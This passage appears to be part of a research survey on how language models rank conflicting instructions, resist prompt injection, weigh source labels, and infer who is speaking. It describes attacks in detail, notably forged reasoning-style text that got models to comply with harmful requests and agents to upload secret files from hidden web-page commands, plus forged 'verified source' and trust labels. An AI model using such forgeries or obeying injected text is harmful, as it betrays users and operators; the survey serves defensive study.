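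Models' resistance to planted instructions varied greatly with what the instruction asked for. On average, they resisted closing a batch of support tickets 97.2% of the time and making an unrequested purchase 88.1% of the time, but they resisted adding a disclaimer only 50.4% of the time and misreporting a small factual detail 50.1% of the time. This pattern would be expected if models judge a request partly by how suspicious it looks, as the earlier example of the password file and the French summary suggested. A security benchmark containing only dangerous requests would miss many of these overrides. In the system-user conflicts, the hardest constraint was a ban on using any tools. Models respected it 52.4% of the time, and 30.4% when the system prompt stated it in a single sentence.

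### Wording, warnings and reasoning

For a later edition, McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each on a revised set of 2,323 conflicts. They presented the planted instruction in four ways, each adding to the one before. Models resisted the instruction in 75.4% of trials when it was simply appended to the tool output, and in 69.6% when formatting made it appear to lie outside that output. Adding a summary of the genuine content before the instruction did not change the average, and adding an explicit request to set the user's task aside lowered it to 64.0%.

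Those averages combine opposite reactions from different models. Nova 2 Lite's resistance fell from 46.2% with the plain version to 12.4% with the most elaborate, while Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 50.6% to 77.2%. Perhaps the open request to abandon the task made the injection easier for Grok to recognize, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

Warnings in the system prompt also helped some models far more than others. The average pass rate on tool conflicts was 63.4% without a warning about tool outputs, 69.3% with a short warning, and 76.2% with a detailed one. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 with reasoning passed 31.0% and Nova 2 Lite passed 31.6%, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. This suggests that much of Grok's failure came from not treating tool output as untrusted unless warned, while Nova's evidently had another cause.

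Reasoning before answering generally helped. On tool conflicts, it raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 77.7% to 93.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% with reasoning off and 97.2% at medium effort. Grok 4.20 gained less, going from 53.2% to 61.2%.

Models did not usually pass by refusing everything that looked odd, though that strategy could score well. In a sample of 10,000 passing replies to tool conflicts, a judge model rated 79% as completing the user's task fully and 17% as completing most of it. The sample excluded two scenario families that require checking tool actions as well as the final reply. Models also passed 98.3% of the tool scenarios that contained no conflict.

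### Up to twelve tiers in ManyIH-Bench

The instruction hierarchy has only a few levels, but real agents may receive instructions from more sources than that. A coding agent may read a system prompt, a company style guide, a skill file, a memory file and a project's settings, several of which arrive under the same role tag. Zhang and colleagues' ManyIH-Bench therefore attaches a priority number to each instruction and includes a rule in the prompt that the instruction with the lower number takes precedence. All the conflicting instructions are in one message, so the model cannot use role tags to rank them.

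The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 coding tasks, the model solves a short Python problem under 12 style instructions with up to 12 priority levels. These instructions conflict over choices such as indentation and naming, with an average of 9.8 conflicts per task, and an average of six instructions remain in force. The other 426 tasks add conflicts to prompts from 46 real agents, using up to seven priority levels. On average, 12.8 instructions remain in force and 6.6 are suppressed. Priorities are assigned at random, so how official an instruction sounds doesn't indicate its priority.

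A task counts as passed only if the reply satisfies every winning instruction and, for coding, the program also passes its tests. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models reached about 40% accuracy, and that accuracy fell steadily as more tiers were added while the number of winning instructions stayed fixed. Holding that number fixed separates the difficulty of sorting priorities from that of following many instructions at once. Changing only the format of the priority tags lowered accuracy by more than 8% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models' responses also changed with the particular numbers used, even when their order stayed the same, whereas a program that compared the numbers would be unaffected.

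### Why the rates differ

Part of the gap between 97.5% and 40% arises because a model must satisfy several instructions to pass a single ManyIH-Bench task. If a model satisfies each of six winning instructions independently with probability p, it satisfies all six with probability p⁶, so a 40% pass rate corresponds to p ≈ 0.86. If GPT-5.4 followed each instruction as reliably as it resolved conflicts in IH-Benchmark, it would pass 0.975⁶, or about 86%, of such tasks, still far more than 40%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the tasks. ManyIH-Bench requires the model to apply a rule it has just read to many numbered instructions, while IH-Benchmark uses role tags on which providers have trained their models.

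| Benchmark | Conflicts in one trial | How the model learns the ranking | What earns a pass or a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHEval | Usually one | Message roles | Doing the higher-ranked task well |
| IH-Benchmark | One | Message roles, sometimes with a warning | Keeping the constraint, or not following the planted instruction |
| ManyIH-Bench | 9.8 on average in coding | Numbers inside one message | Satisfying every winning instruction |

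Averaging matters too. IH-Benchmark's first edition gave each scenario equal weight, and more than three quarters of its conflicts involve tools. For Qwen 3 235B the overall rate is

(459 × 64.5 + 1,536 × 7.4) / 1,995 = 20.5%

The same replies would give 36% if system-user and user-tool conflicts counted equally, as they do in the later edition. That edition's overall figure of 32.9% for Qwen is therefore not evidence that the model improved.

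Scoring can make a stricter prompt appear to reduce compliance. In the later edition, strengthening a one-sentence system rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal lowered it to 85.0%, because a model then also had to use the scripted refusal to pass. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1% at this step. In some of those failures, the model may have followed the rule but not the script, which a developer would hardly consider an override.

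None of these benchmarks fully separates the role tag from the order and wording of the instructions, so their override rates reflect the whole prompt. This criticism motivated WhoWins.

### Noticing, resolving and carrying out

A failed trial does not show where the model went wrong. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to sort failures into three stages. In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction. In a resolution failure, it mentions the relevant instructions but prioritizes the wrong one. In a realization failure, the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply violates it.

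One study took conflicts between system and user instructions from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request. Each length had 541 formatting conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts, in which the system message protects a secret or controls access. The study tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used the original IHEval code to check whether each reply complied, then used an evaluator model to review the reasoning behind each failure.

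Longer conversations generally produced more failures and changed their cause. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen's failures on formatting conflicts came mostly at the resolution stage. With more exchanges after the system message, most came at the identification stage. Gemma showed a similar shift, with few failures overall. On safety conflicts, however, Qwen still failed mostly at the resolution stage, while most of Claude's failures came at the realization stage. In one realization failure, the user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model's reasoning included the rule that the reply must not contain a secret access code, but the model wrote the access code into the pseudocode.

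The remedy depends on the stage at which the model fails. Repeating a system rule near the end of the prompt could help a model that has lost track of it, but would do less for one that states the rule correctly and then breaks it. Kariyappa and Suh also found that models can often detect a conflict they fail to act on. They told Gemma to answer only in English and later asked it to rewrite its reply in French. It kept to English in 61.7% of trials after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. When they asked Gemma whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length.

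They used this ability to build two monitors that run on the same model. One checks the input for conflicts while the model drafts its reply, and the other reviews the finished draft. Reviewing drafts cut failures on formatting conflicts by 81 to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In tests on Gemma, it raised the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input check. On safety conflicts, the monitors often accepted refusals in which Claude quoted the phrase it was supposed to protect.

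The division of failures into stages is tentative because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge. The boundary between identification and resolution is also unclear. Their definitions treat a missed conflict as a resolution failure, but their rule for converting the evaluator's labels into stages counts it as an identification failure. Some apparent failures to find instructions in long conversations may therefore be failures to notice that two instructions conflict.

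### What training changes

Hierarchy training has to teach a model to reject conflicting instructions without teaching it to refuse whenever a word like "password" appears. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of reinforcement-learning tasks built at OpenAI for this purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes similar replies more likely.

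They define correct behaviour as a shrinking set of permitted replies. Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain those that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the system message. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the developer requires valid JSON and the user wants French, the model can satisfy both by replying with JSON in French. If the user instead wants plain prose with no JSON, no reply can satisfy both, so the developer's requirement stands. Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, although the formula, if applied to a whole message, would also discard harmless requests that arrive with a conflicting one.

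Each task consists of a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or withholding a PIN, so that a low reward indicates poor handling of the conflict rather than a hard task. Code grades the replies because a language-model judge can be fooled, and the model being trained might learn to exploit that. An attacker model without safety training fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the reply passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The conflicts therefore get harder as the trained model improves.

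One group of tasks gives no credit for refusing, to keep models from scoring well by refusing everything. In these tasks, the higher-ranked instruction might give a password and state that it is not confidential, and the attacker rewrites a harmless request to make it look forbidden.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, with some general tasks mixed in to preserve its other abilities. All the measures below range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

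| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 0.841 | 0.941 |
| System v. user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer v. user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System v. developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (hierarchy conflicts and injections) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
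| Harmless requests that look forbidden, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The average failure rate fell from 15.9% to 5.9%. The three conflict rows come from conversations unlike the training tasks, so the model learned something more general than how to keep a PIN secret. But its handling of conflicts between system and developer did not improve. Its perfect score on the internal injection test covers only a fixed set of attacks. People who refined their attacks against the trained model still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

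The trained model did worse in ordinary conversation, winning fewer chat comparisons and scoring 0.06 lower on the preference score, while its science and mathematics results held steady. On a separate set of safety-sensitive conversations, with a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with little change in helpfulness.

Comparing models on robustness alone can lead a developer to pick one that refuses too much. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on the safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

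Later training work also relies on answers that code can produce or check. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions, such as a system message and a user might give, and runs a Python program for each to generate the preferred and rejected replies. It measures transfer on selected parts of IHEval and IH-Benchmark, among other tests. As developers train models on more data of this kind, high scores on plain formatting conflicts will be weaker evidence of how a model handles requests that no program can grade.

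## Source labels attached to factual claims

The instruction hierarchy doesn't rank factual claims. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) points out that an agent could ignore a document's request to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task. A source label can indicate how far the agent should trust that account.

A model can rely on source labels too little, by believing a claim that the application has marked as untrusted, or too much, by accepting a false claim because the application has marked it as trusted.

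Early research on how models weigh evidence left out source labels. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, using one web passage that argued yes and another that argued no. The passages came without web addresses or publication dates, so the models had to judge them mostly by their text. Wan and colleagues recorded which answer each model gave, then edited the passages to see which changes made them more convincing. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone had little effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding an opening sentence that said the passage was about the question made it substantially more convincing. The models tested, which included LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant, are long out of date.

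### The same claim under two labels

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the source label. They used 450 tasks in which a model chooses its next tool call and fills in the arguments, writing 250 themselves and adapting the rest from two existing agent benchmarks. The context includes the user's request, trusted records and some less reliable material, such as old memories or notes from outsiders. A policy in the prompt states which kinds of source may determine the action.

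The researchers then added one more claim, which either supported the correct choice or named a competing one. A line above the claim marked it as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The two versions in each pair differed only in that label.

They measured the model's support for the correct tool or argument with the score

v = Σ ln(qₜ / (1 − qₜ))

where qₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of the correct answer, given the tokens before it. A higher score means more support. The table shows the average change across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Llama-3.3-70B.

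| Added claim | Trusted label | Untrusted label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing: fall in score | 2.079 | 1.098 | 0.981 |
| Supporting: rise in score | 0.448 | −0.052 | 0.500 |

The label changed the effect of competing claims by 0.981 and that of supporting claims by 0.500, a difference of 0.481. An untrusted competing claim still had 53% (1.098 / 2.079) of the effect of a trusted one. The policy did not authorise untrusted notes to determine the action, so a model that fully followed it would have given such a claim no weight.

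The 0.481 figure is less reliable than the individual gaps. Llama's value was 1.396, while the other three models ranged from 0.093 to 0.309. The supporting and competing claims also had different content, which could have affected the comparison. Liao and colleagues ran a stricter test on a partly different set of four models, keeping one competing claim in place and changing only its label. The claim lowered the score by 1.15 more when it was labeled as trusted, and the gap was positive for every model.

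### Why scores move more than actions

The label affected the models' actions much less often. Liao and colleagues had the same four models and DeepSeek-V2-Lite generate complete actions. Switching the label changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing claim and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. For competing claims, the rate ranged from 0.8% on Qwen3-4B to 15.0% on DeepSeek.

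A score can fall a long way without changing the action, because the model generates the most probable token and the correct one is often far more probable than the rest. For an answer one token long, a fall of 2.079 divides the odds of the correct answer by eight, and a fall of 1.098 divides them by three. If the model starts out 99% confident in the correct answer, the trusted competing claim reduces its confidence to 93% and the untrusted one to 97%, so the action is the same. If it starts at 80%, the trusted claim reduces its confidence to 33% and the untrusted one to 57%. With only two candidate answers, the label would determine which one the model generates.

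Scores and actions differ more for longer answers. The score sums the changes across all tokens, so ten small falls can add up to a large one without changing which token the model picks at any position. Claims that support the correct answer are even less able to change the action, because the rest of the context already favours that answer.

Labeling a competing claim untrusted prevented about half of the extra errors that a trusted one caused. The error rate was 6.7% without a competing claim, 12.2% with a trusted one and 9.5% with an untrusted one. Changing the label from trusted to untrusted turned 4.0% of answers from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. An error here is any departure from the original correct answer, although a trusted current record might legitimately change what the agent should do.

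Labels made much less difference when the model had no better evidence. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B and Mistral, Liao and colleagues removed one piece of evidence that supported the correct answer, and the models then got 58.7% of answers wrong. The error rate fell to 6.1% when the evidence was restored under a trusted label and to 7.7% when it was restored as an external note, which had no authority to settle the action. The evidence was true, so using it led to the right answer, but a false claim in the same position might have been almost as persuasive.

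In one baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two when it had all the context. It chose four without the user's authorisation, and went back to two when the old preference was also removed. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons across the four models in the scoring tests. An agent can therefore pass an ordinary test but still act on unauthorised information if a lookup fails.

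Stating the policy in the prompt reduced errors. Without it, the models made errors in 15.9% of cases with a trusted competing claim and 14.9% with an untrusted one, so the label alone hardly improved accuracy. With the policy, those rates fell to 12.2% and 9.5%. Most of the benefit for untrusted claims came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

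### Claims attributed to a verified source

Kumar and Chopra tested the opposite error, in which a model gives too much weight to a favourable label. They asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, then repeated each question with a note that attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed "verified source" and gave no evidence. A flip is a change from the correct answer without the note to the wrong answer with it.

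The note flipped 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, including 45% for Qwen3.5-27B and 83% for each of the two OLMo models. It flipped only 0.6% for the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, although the scoring code could interpret only about 77% of that model's replies. The table compares the note with a user who claims to be a domain expert and endorses the same wrong answer. The table's last two columns come from a separate set of 1,024 questions.

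| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source note | Rise in wrong answers, source note | Rise in wrong answers, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

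Testing GPT-5.4 or Grok only for agreement with mistaken users would miss this problem almost entirely. The difference between the effects of the user's claim and the source note was smaller on Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, where the claim had 85% and 75% of the note's effect, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

The original comparison also changed more than the speaker. The source note came before the question and sounded certain, while the user's claim came after it and included the words "pretty sure". Kumar and Chopra therefore ran a closer comparison on three open-weight models. Each prompt identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim word for word. The models still agreed more with the wrong answer when it came from the source, by 20 points on Qwen3.5, 50 on GPT-OSS and 34 on OLMo-3.1. Moving the claim to the other side of the question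 changed these gaps by less than 3 points.

The wording of the attribution also had a large effect. On Gemma-4, the rate of wrong answers was about 13% when the note hedged its claim, 21% when it was more assertive, and 66 to 67% when it mentioned a verified source. All five open-weight models flipped least often with the hedged wording and most often with the verified-source wording. *Control Illusion* reports a similar effect for instructions, which can be more persuasive when accompanied by a claimed social rank.

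### Removing the source signal inside the model

Kumar and Chopra then tested whether models process the two kinds of endorsement differently. They averaged a model's internal activations on prompts with the source note and subtracted the average on prompts without it. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents the note's effect. They found a direction for the user's claim in the same way.

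To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, they calculated

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This subtracts only the part of h that lies along v. If the model used one process for both endorsements, removing either direction should reduce agreement with the source about as much as agreement with the user. The table shows the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Source direction removed: source note | Source direction removed: user's claim | User direction removed: source note | User direction removed: user's claim |
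|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing each direction had a larger effect on the endorsement it was fitted to. This separation was clearest in GPT-OSS and only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 in all three models. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the directions share a large component for the presence of an endorsement and differ in a smaller one for who made it, but they did not isolate these components.

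The method did not work on every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the general assistant persona reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction, so the result does not show that the effect was specific to the source direction. In Gemma-4, a related direction fitted to source endorsements tracked whether an endorsement was present but hardly affected whether the model followed it. Developers should also be cautious about using the technique as a fix, because Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models could still benefit from correct sources after the intervention.

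### Who wrote the label

In these studies, models gave too much weight to claims labeled untrusted and to the words "verified source". The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that one model has both faults to the same degree. But both show that a claim's content and wording can influence a model even when the claim's source gives the model little reason to believe it.

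Whether a model should follow a "verified" label depends on who wrote it. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and the application attaches the label only to sources that are right 95% of the time. If such a source disagrees, the odds for the model's answer change from 9:1 to 9:19. Its answer is then only 32% likely to be right, so it should switch. If an attacker typed the same words beside a chosen answer, the label provides no evidence and the odds should stay at 9:1. A model that switches its answer in Kumar and Chopra's test therefore makes a factual error, but switching would be reasonable if the model had good grounds to think the application had checked the source.

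The note's text gives no such grounds. Liao and colleagues' labels have the same weakness because they are also ordinary text, not a record of how the information arrived. If a model can't distinguish a forged label from a real one, an attacker who replaces "untrusted" with "trusted" gains the full gap of 0.981. Labels built into a model's architecture are meant to prevent such forgery.

Kumar and Chopra also placed the endorsement in a system message and in a block presented as a retrieved document. The system message should carry more authority, because it normally comes from the developer while an outsider might write the document, but it did not consistently have more influence. On Qwen3.5, the wrong-answer rate was 27% with the system message and 41% with the document. On OLMo-3.1, the rates were 43% and 64%. GPT-OSS and OLMo-2 were slightly more susceptible to the system message. The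 tests used fixed prompts rather than live searches, and the OLMo tests used fewer than 100 questions each.

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested genuine and forged labels together on malicious tasks that one agent sent to another. A strong warning that the message was untrusted raised the receiving agent's refusal rate by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weak warning raised it by about a quarter to a half as much. Adding a forged claim that the message came from the local user made the strong warning less effective overall, though the effect varied between agent programs. Han notes that both labels are natural-language claims, with no cryptographic proof of the sender. The application's warning works only if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's claim.

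### Recognising a reliable source and using it

A model may be able to identify the more reliable source but not use that information when choosing between claims. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of accuracy. They then swapped the records and left the claims unchanged. If a model always chose the source with the better record, the swap would change its choices by 100 percentage points.

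Source labels had an effect of 100 points on GPT-6 Sol, 33 on Claude Opus 4.7, 6 on GPT-5.4 and zero on Qwen3.8-27B. All four models identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time when asked directly. The scenarios did not establish which claim was true, so a small effect doesn't necessarily mean a model was wrong. GPT-5.4, for example, responded strongly to whether reports came from independent evidence, which had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol.

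An explicit rule can make a model use information it would otherwise neglect. In the same experiments, adding a weighting rule to a structured list of the evidence increased the effect of source records by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found a related problem in vision-language models, which gave a news outlet's name more weight than the evidence in its article. Telling them to judge only the evidence reduced this effect by 89%, which suggests they could assess the evidence but did not do so by default.

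### Keeping source information when passing claims on

Research agents often work in stages, with one model reading web pages and another writing an answer from its notes. The second model can't weigh a source label that the notes leave out. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) studied this in *LaunderBench*, using invented claims that several pages repeated. In one example, the pages all gave the same founding date for a fictional town, but their citations all led back to an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing.

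Seven of the 12 models presented such claims as established in 29 to 96% of 100 scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in 0 to 5%. When one of the pages carried an editor's note stating the claim was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model's rate exceeded 4%. The models responded to an explicit warning, but many didn't reach the same conclusion from the citations.

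Some models had low rates even though they were not following the citations. Jiao and colleagues rewrote the pages in neutral language and changed only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 presented 93 of 100 claims as established when they had two independent origins and 4 of 100 when they had one. Claude Haiku 4.5 presented 75 as established with two origins and 68 with one, so its low rate in the main test had come mostly from wording such as the forum author's admission of doubt.

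Jiao and colleagues then tested what information was retained from one stage to the next. A model read the pages, wrote a summary and classified the claim's origin. The same model later answered the question without access to the pages. The table shows the counts for the 100 claims with weak origins.

| Model | Weak origins it identified | Claims called established, own summary only | With its own label added | With Claude Opus's summary and correct label |
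|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised nearly every weak origin, but its summaries usually did not preserve that judgement. Attaching its own labels to the claims fixed most of the problem. GPT-4o-mini gained much less because it had misclassified most of the origins. With correct labels from Claude Opus, the four models also accepted all 384 well-supported claims, so they had not simply become more cautious. Labels written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as labels in a structured data field. Asking the models to explain each claim's basis in their own prose also stopped them from calling any weak claim established, but they then accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones.

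Because the answering models rely on labels, they tend to repeat labeling errors. Jiao and colleagues repeated the test with less reliable classifiers, and the answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong. An attacker who could write the label would control almost every answer, so the application must generate it separately and stop text on the web pages from replacing it. The classifier must also judge the pages correctly, and it may be vulnerable to persuasive text on them. The experiments passed on only one claim at a time and always showed which pages cited which, whereas real websites often copy claims without linking to the original.

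## How models infer who is speaking

An agent that obeys a command in a web page may have processed the command as though the user had typed it, or it may have kept track of the command's source and obeyed anyway. Both failures produce the same output, so researchers have looked inside models to tell them apart. The distinction affects the remedy, because a stronger source signal would help with the first failure but do little for the second.

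Ye and colleagues argue for the first explanation, which they call role confusion. They claim that a model infers who is speaking from a passage's style, its position and any explicit statement of who wrote it, and that these cues outweigh the role tag. The model then treats text that sounds like the user as having the user's authority, even inside a tool message.

### Building a role probe

As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the token from a weighted sum of those numbers. Ordinary chats are poor training data for a probe that detects roles. Messages with a user tag also sound like users, so the probe could succeed by learning style alone. Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

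1. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from web text and similar sources, none of it written as chat.
2. They copied each passage five times and put the copies under the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags.
3. They ran the copies through the model and collected the hidden states of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained a classifier at each layer to predict the tag from the hidden state of a single token.
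5. They applied the classifier to conversations in which the style and the tag disagreed.

For a hidden state h, the classifier gives each role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where w_r and b_r are learned weights and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call P(user | h) the token's Userness. CoTness is the corresponding figure for reasoning, or "chain of thought". Every passage appears under every tag, so its wording cannot help the probe during training. They also added random filler so that position would not reveal the tag.

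They first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. With all the tags removed, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a user tag, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

They then tested four models on 200 real conversations, moving text written by users from user tags to tool tags. This reproduces the conflict in a typical prompt injection.

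| Model | Userness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under the tool tag was 76 to 88%, whereas it would be close to zero if the tag determined the result. The tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. Text in the assistant's style changed even less and kept 85 to 98% Assistantness under a tool tag.

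### Forged reasoning

Reasoning models are trained to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning. If a model recognizes that reasoning by its style, it should also act on conclusions that an attacker writes in the same style. To test this, Ye and colleagues had a second language model write passages that sounded like the target model's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They sent each passage with the request in a single message and did not revise it based on the target's responses.

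The chat experiment used 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models from 2025: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The requests alone, or with standard jailbreaks, succeeded in 0 to 4% of attempts. Forged reasoning succeeded in about 60% of attempts on average. Its success rates were above 80% on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17 and 52% on the GPT-5 models. It also worked on GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2 (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%).

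In the agent experiment, each of 100 web pages contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and 0 to 2% on the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70% on every model. In one transcript, the agent first noted that it should not upload secrets, then adopted the forged conclusion and uploaded them.

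Two further tests separated the effect of the argument from the effect of its style. In the first, the forged passages gave absurd reasons for complying, such as the user's green shirt. These succeeded about as often as plausible reasons (60% versus 63%). In the second, a language model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument without the style of the target model's reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

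The argument's phrasing therefore had a very large effect, even though its quality made almost no difference. A model evaluating the justification would have rejected the green shirt as a reason. The forgery seems to work because the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached, so training a model to spot bad arguments might not protect it.

Arguments can also persuade models. In Ni's tests on factual questions, a wrong claim misled Qwen3.5-27B more often when a false argument came with it. That argument was relevant to a question the model still had to answer. Persuasive text can apparently work by giving a model reasons or by imitating a trusted speaker, and a test of one provides little evidence about the other.

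Rewriting a passage may change more than its style, so Ye and colleagues also altered one feature at a time on gpt-oss-20b.

| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| First-person pronouns replaced | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into ordinary prose | 42% | 26% |
| All these markers of style removed | 20% | 10% |

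Replacing a single phrase is the cleanest of these tests because it leaves the argument intact, and it still cut success by 19 points. The unaltered forgeries also scored higher on CoTness than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%.

### From role confusion to attack success

Ye and colleagues next checked whether the probe could predict an attack's success before the model generated anything. They grouped 626 forged-reasoning attempts on gpt-oss-20b by CoTness. Success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Half of these attempts used the rewritten forgeries, so part of this difference repeats the earlier result from removing the style.

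The agent version is a better test because the command never changed. Ye and colleagues placed it inside 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user or imitated another model's chat format. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. They summarised the results with the regression

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01u + 0.84 (if the framing declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool)

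where u is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. For a framing that declares an assistant, predicted success is about 10% at u = 0 and 70% at u = 0.5. Declaring that the text came from the user has the same effect as raising u by 0.14. Userness therefore predicted success even among framings that declared the same role.

But an attack can still fail when Userness is high. On gpt-oss-120b, text written by users kept 85% Userness under a tool tag, yet the plain upload command almost never worked. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns. If so, unfamiliar requests may succeed more often.

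Position has a similar effect on system text. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had nearly 100% Systemness, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in had about 5%. Ye and colleagues also used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's in 160 conflicts. This gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.)

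But a low probe score does not mean that a tag has no effect on the model's behaviour. In WhoWins, when an operator's line came last, the gpt-oss models followed it much more often in a real developer message than as labelled user text. These trials show that a late tag can still change what a model does, though they don't directly contradict the probe because they used the developer tag, not the system tag.

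### Predicting and steering the outcome

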